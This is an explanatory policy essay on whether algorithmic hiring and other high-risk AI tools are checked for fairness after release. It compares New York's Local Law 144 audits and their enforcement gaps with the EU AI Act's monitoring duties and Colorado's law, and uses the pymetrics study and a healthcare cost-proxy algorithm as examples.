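Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. One audit with test data gave fictitious applicants random scores, and another used data that produced equal selection rates for every group. Neither audit could show how the tool treats real people. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the city's formula and divides by the highest rate.

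Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 audit reports from 2023 and found them for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, or renewed the audit after the search ended. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the audits they replaced. The audits often did not identify the version of the tool, so readers could not tell whether a ratio had changed because of different applicants or different software. Several employers posted the new audit at the old web address and erased the earlier one, which makes it harder to follow a tool over time.

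### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency responsible for the law, mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors had made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law.

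Even a working complaints line would miss many violations. Candidates usually learn from the employer's notice that software is assessing them, so if an employer sends no notice and posts no audit, they are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. All 32 came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so reviewers could find faults in audits but could not tell whether other employers had failed to commission one, which is probably the more common violation.

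The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported. Without such a process, it had little basis for judging how widespread violations were.

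Enforcement may become stricter. Since early 2026, the department has had a new commissioner, more money, more staff and a research division for data-driven investigations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to review their automated hiring tools. WilmerHale and DLA Piper are law firms that advise employers on enforcement risks, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, so all three firms have a commercial interest in predicting tougher enforcement.

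### Averages that hide a disparity

Even with stricter enforcement, an audit that combines different jobs can show parity between groups when no single job has it. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. In each job, the group selected less often has an impact ratio of 0.67. Across both jobs, the tool selects 100 of 200 applicants from each group, so the combined ratio is 1.00.

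In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in the records of pymetrics, a company whose software assessed applicants by how they played online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90.

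The researchers then examined each position separately, following US employment guidelines. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio across all positions | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
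| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if selected at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The affected positions attracted a large share of applications, partly because a test detects a disparity more easily when a position has more applicants, so it probably missed disparities in some smaller positions. The researchers also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants did not state theirs.

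The headline of an article about the study, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), goes slightly too far. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, before New York enforced Local Law 144, so none of these tools had passed an audit under that law. The study does show that the kind of averaging the city permits can hide a disparity. The example in the city's rules appears to combine data from several employers without separating their jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately. Separate reporting would leave fewer people in each calculation, so small employers would more often get an inconclusive result.

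The study is also evidence about checks before release. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers it had funded confirmed that it had constrained seven models during training to avoid adverse impact. Real applicants still faced adverse impact at one in ten positions. The study did not compare the same models before and after release, so it cannot show whether their fairness changed or the original tests missed something.

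Adverse impact doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and could not say whether a fairer model would have worked equally well.

### The EU AI Act's duties in order of use

Most of the AI Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants, score people's credit, decide on public benefits or support certain police work. If a company buys a tool that ranks CVs, the tool's developer is the provider and the company is the deployer. Six articles affect whether anyone keeps checking the tool's fairness.

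Article 9 requires the provider to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the tool's lifecycle. This process covers risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and the provider must update its assessment using data collected after release. The article is more exact about testing, which must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". But the provider must do that testing before release, and the article doesn't expressly require the provider to repeat it.

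Article 10 requires the provider to examine the tool's training, validation and testing data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce that bias. A provider that never retrains the tool could argue that it fulfilled this duty in full before release.

Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not fairness, to remain consistent throughout the lifecycle. It does require providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This would apply to software that retrained itself each day on arrests made by the patrols it had directed, but not to a bank's fixed credit model, even though the bank's refusals affect the credit histories later used as inputs to the model.

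Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. If the instructions don't mention comparing groups, the deployer would be free to monitor only crashes and overall accuracy.

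Article 72 is the main provision on post-market monitoring. It requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the tool still complies with the Act. The data can come from deployers or other sources, but police forces need not hand over sensitive operational data. The provider of a face recognition system might therefore never see the records that would reveal a gap.

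Finally, Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so hiring software that unlawfully rejects women could qualify. A widening gap between groups counts as an incident only once someone concludes that it breaks the law. A provider that never compares groups is also unlikely to become aware of such an incident, so the deadline may never start.

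### Whether the Act requires anyone to measure fairness after release

None of the six articles expressly requires comparing outcomes between groups after release. There is a good argument that Articles 9 and 72 together imply this requirement, as the OECD's AI Principles do, because a provider can't manage the risk of discrimination without measuring it. Unlike the Principles, the AI Act is binding, assigns the task to the provider and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of many of its duties.

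A provider might reply that it manages the risk in other ways, such as investigating complaints and checking that applicants still resemble those in its test data. This reply is weak for a hiring tool, because rejected applicants rarely know how others fared and an update can change the results for the same kinds of applicants. It is stronger for a system used on few people, where differences between groups would mostly be due to chance. Even if a court required the provider to compare groups' results, the provider would still choose the metric, the tolerated gap and how often to check.

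The Act also has an exception for older systems. A high-risk system released before the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. An older hiring tool could therefore become less fair because its applicants had changed, yet remain exempt because nobody had altered the software.

### Dates, sensitive data and missing standards

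The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would delay them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports that a political agreement has since postponed the requirements, apparently to those dates.

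The original Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not in this protected category, so providers can measure gaps between sexes or age groups under the ordinary data protection rules.

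The exception does not cover deployers, although the company that receives the applications is often best placed to ask applicants about their ethnicity. The Omnibus proposal would let deployers use such data too, under similar safeguards, and would extend the exception beyond high-risk systems. This would remove one obstacle to measuring fairness in use, but would not require anyone to measure it.

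The Act also required the Commission to adopt a template for post-market monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus proposal replaced this binding template with guidance. This would give flexibility to providers with very different products, but they could depart from the guidance, and a binding template would have been an obvious place to require results by group.

Technical standards could still supply the missing detail. Once the Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The most relevant standard, prEN 18283, deals with concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. It is a draft, as the prefix "prEN" indicates, so following it does not give a provider that presumption.

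### Colorado's annual review

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required deployers to review each high-risk system at least once a year to ensure it was not causing discrimination. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, the state appears to have replaced it with a narrower law based on notices, explanations and human review, which drops the annual review.

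### The case for intervals and the case for continuous monitoring

A fixed audit interval makes a breach easy to prove, because anyone can read the date on an audit. New York also specified the metric and made employers publish the results, so outsiders could study more than a hundred audits and find their faults. The EU's monitoring plans will go into technical documentation for the authorities, and the Act does not require providers to publish the monitoring results.

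A system can change the day after a periodic audit. Amsterdam's welfare model failed within months, and British police reversed a change to their match threshold within weeks. An annual audit could have missed both. An audit of a hosted language model can also stop applying when the provider replaces the model. Continuous monitoring suits these cases better if the system handles enough people and the monitoring accounts for the false alarms that repeated tests produce.

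Continuous monitoring also has a weakness, because it depends on the organisation being monitored. A provider that sells a hiring tool has little commercial reason to look for a gap that could force it to withdraw the product. New York requires an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But an EU provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, while a New York employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

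The EU's law is better suited to keeping a system fair, because it connects monitoring to correction and puts duties on the provider, which can change the software. New York's law puts the whole duty on employers, who often cannot change the software. But New York's law is easier to enforce, and the city still struggled to enforce it. EU regulators will have to judge whether a monitoring plan is adequate, which takes more expertise than checking a date and a table of ratios.

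### An audit of the wrong objective

A system can pass the checks under either design even if it predicts the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu give the example of an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the percentage of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

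An impact ratio would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up only about 12% of the people in that study, so the algorithm was already selecting them at a higher rate than white patients. A test of whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups would have missed the problem too. Researchers found it by comparing the scores with patients' actual health.

Hiring tools carry the same risk. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of success, so its objective was to find people who played the games the way those employees did. One example in New York's rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An auditor can calculate impact ratios for either tool without checking whether the score is related to job performance.

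Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why a proxy such as cost represents the real goal. The AI Act covers part of this by requiring some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Deployers can use this assessment to question the objective, but they need to repeat it when circumstances change. For example, a hospital's spending may match its patients' needs fairly well when it adopts a model, but no longer do so after a change in insurance rules makes it harder for one group to get care.
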